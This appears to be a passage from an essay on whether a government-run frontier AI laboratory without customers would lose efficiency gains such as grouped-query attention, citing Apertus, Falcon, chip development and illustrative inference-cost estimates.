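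Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released in 2025, was much cheaper to serve. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads, so its cache takes 328 KB per token instead of the 2.6 MB ordinary attention would need. Like Meta with Llama 3 8B, the Swiss team trained a version with only 8 billion parameters on the same amount of text. A team that cared only about peak performance would have had little reason to do this. Public institutions evidently design for cheap serving when they want people to use their models, but the Swiss team could copy grouped-query attention from Google, which had already published it.

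The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by Abu Dhabi's government, is a better example of independent discovery. It developed a form of attention almost identical to grouped-query attention at about the same time as Google, and used it in its Falcon models of 2023. The institute also wanted a smaller cache. It had some commercial motive, because it hoped businesses would use Falcon, but it didn't depend on selling the models' answers.

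None of this shows what a public laboratory would do at the frontier. BLOOM and Apertus were both well behind the strongest models when they came out, and their developers had far less computing power than the leading companies.

### If a government ran frontier AI

Some people want a government, or several together, to take over the development of the most capable AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Others have proposed an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. These proposals mostly concern security, safety and who would control the result. Hardly anyone seems to have asked whether such a project would become less efficient without products, so the arguments on both sides must rely on indirect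 evidence.

The argument that a laboratory without customers would have missed some methods rests on the small savings. A company with a serving bill of several billion dollars can pay a team to look for a 1% saving, and competitors' prices force it to keep looking. A public laboratory might also give its researchers free chip time, and they would then have little reason to economise unless it limited how much each could use.

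Even without customers, a modern laboratory would have a large inference bill. If a public project employed 1,000 researchers who each used $1,000 of agent work a day for 250 days a year, it would spend $250 million a year on agents. If rollouts cost the same amount again, a 1% saving on the total would be worth $5 million a year, enough to pay a small team of engineers. These figures are invented, but some of OpenAI's researchers already spend far more than $1,000 a day on agents. RAND also notes that American companies optimise within fixed compute budgets, which suggests that a limited supply of chips could provide enough pressure.

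The second argument seems stronger for methods that speed up rollouts and agents, because the laboratory would use them every day. It would have less reason to develop small distilled models or ways to store millions of customers' conversations, but these mainly widen access, so their absence might not matter to a project judged only by its strongest model.

A laboratory without customers could lose more in hardware. Designing a chip is so expensive that it makes financial sense only if the designer expects to use or sell many of them. Google built its first TPU because it expected heavy use of voice search, and Nvidia's GPUs came from the market for computer games. A government project could buy such chips as long as other customers kept paying for new generations of them. If the project replaced the commercial industry, it would have to pay for more of that development itself.

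The same is true of algorithms. A public project could use vLLM or Google's grouped-query attention for free, as Apertus's developers did with the latter, but it couldn't use methods that companies keep secret. A government would acquire a leading laboratory's engineers and unpublished methods if it took the laboratory over, but it would have to rediscover those methods if it started from nothing.
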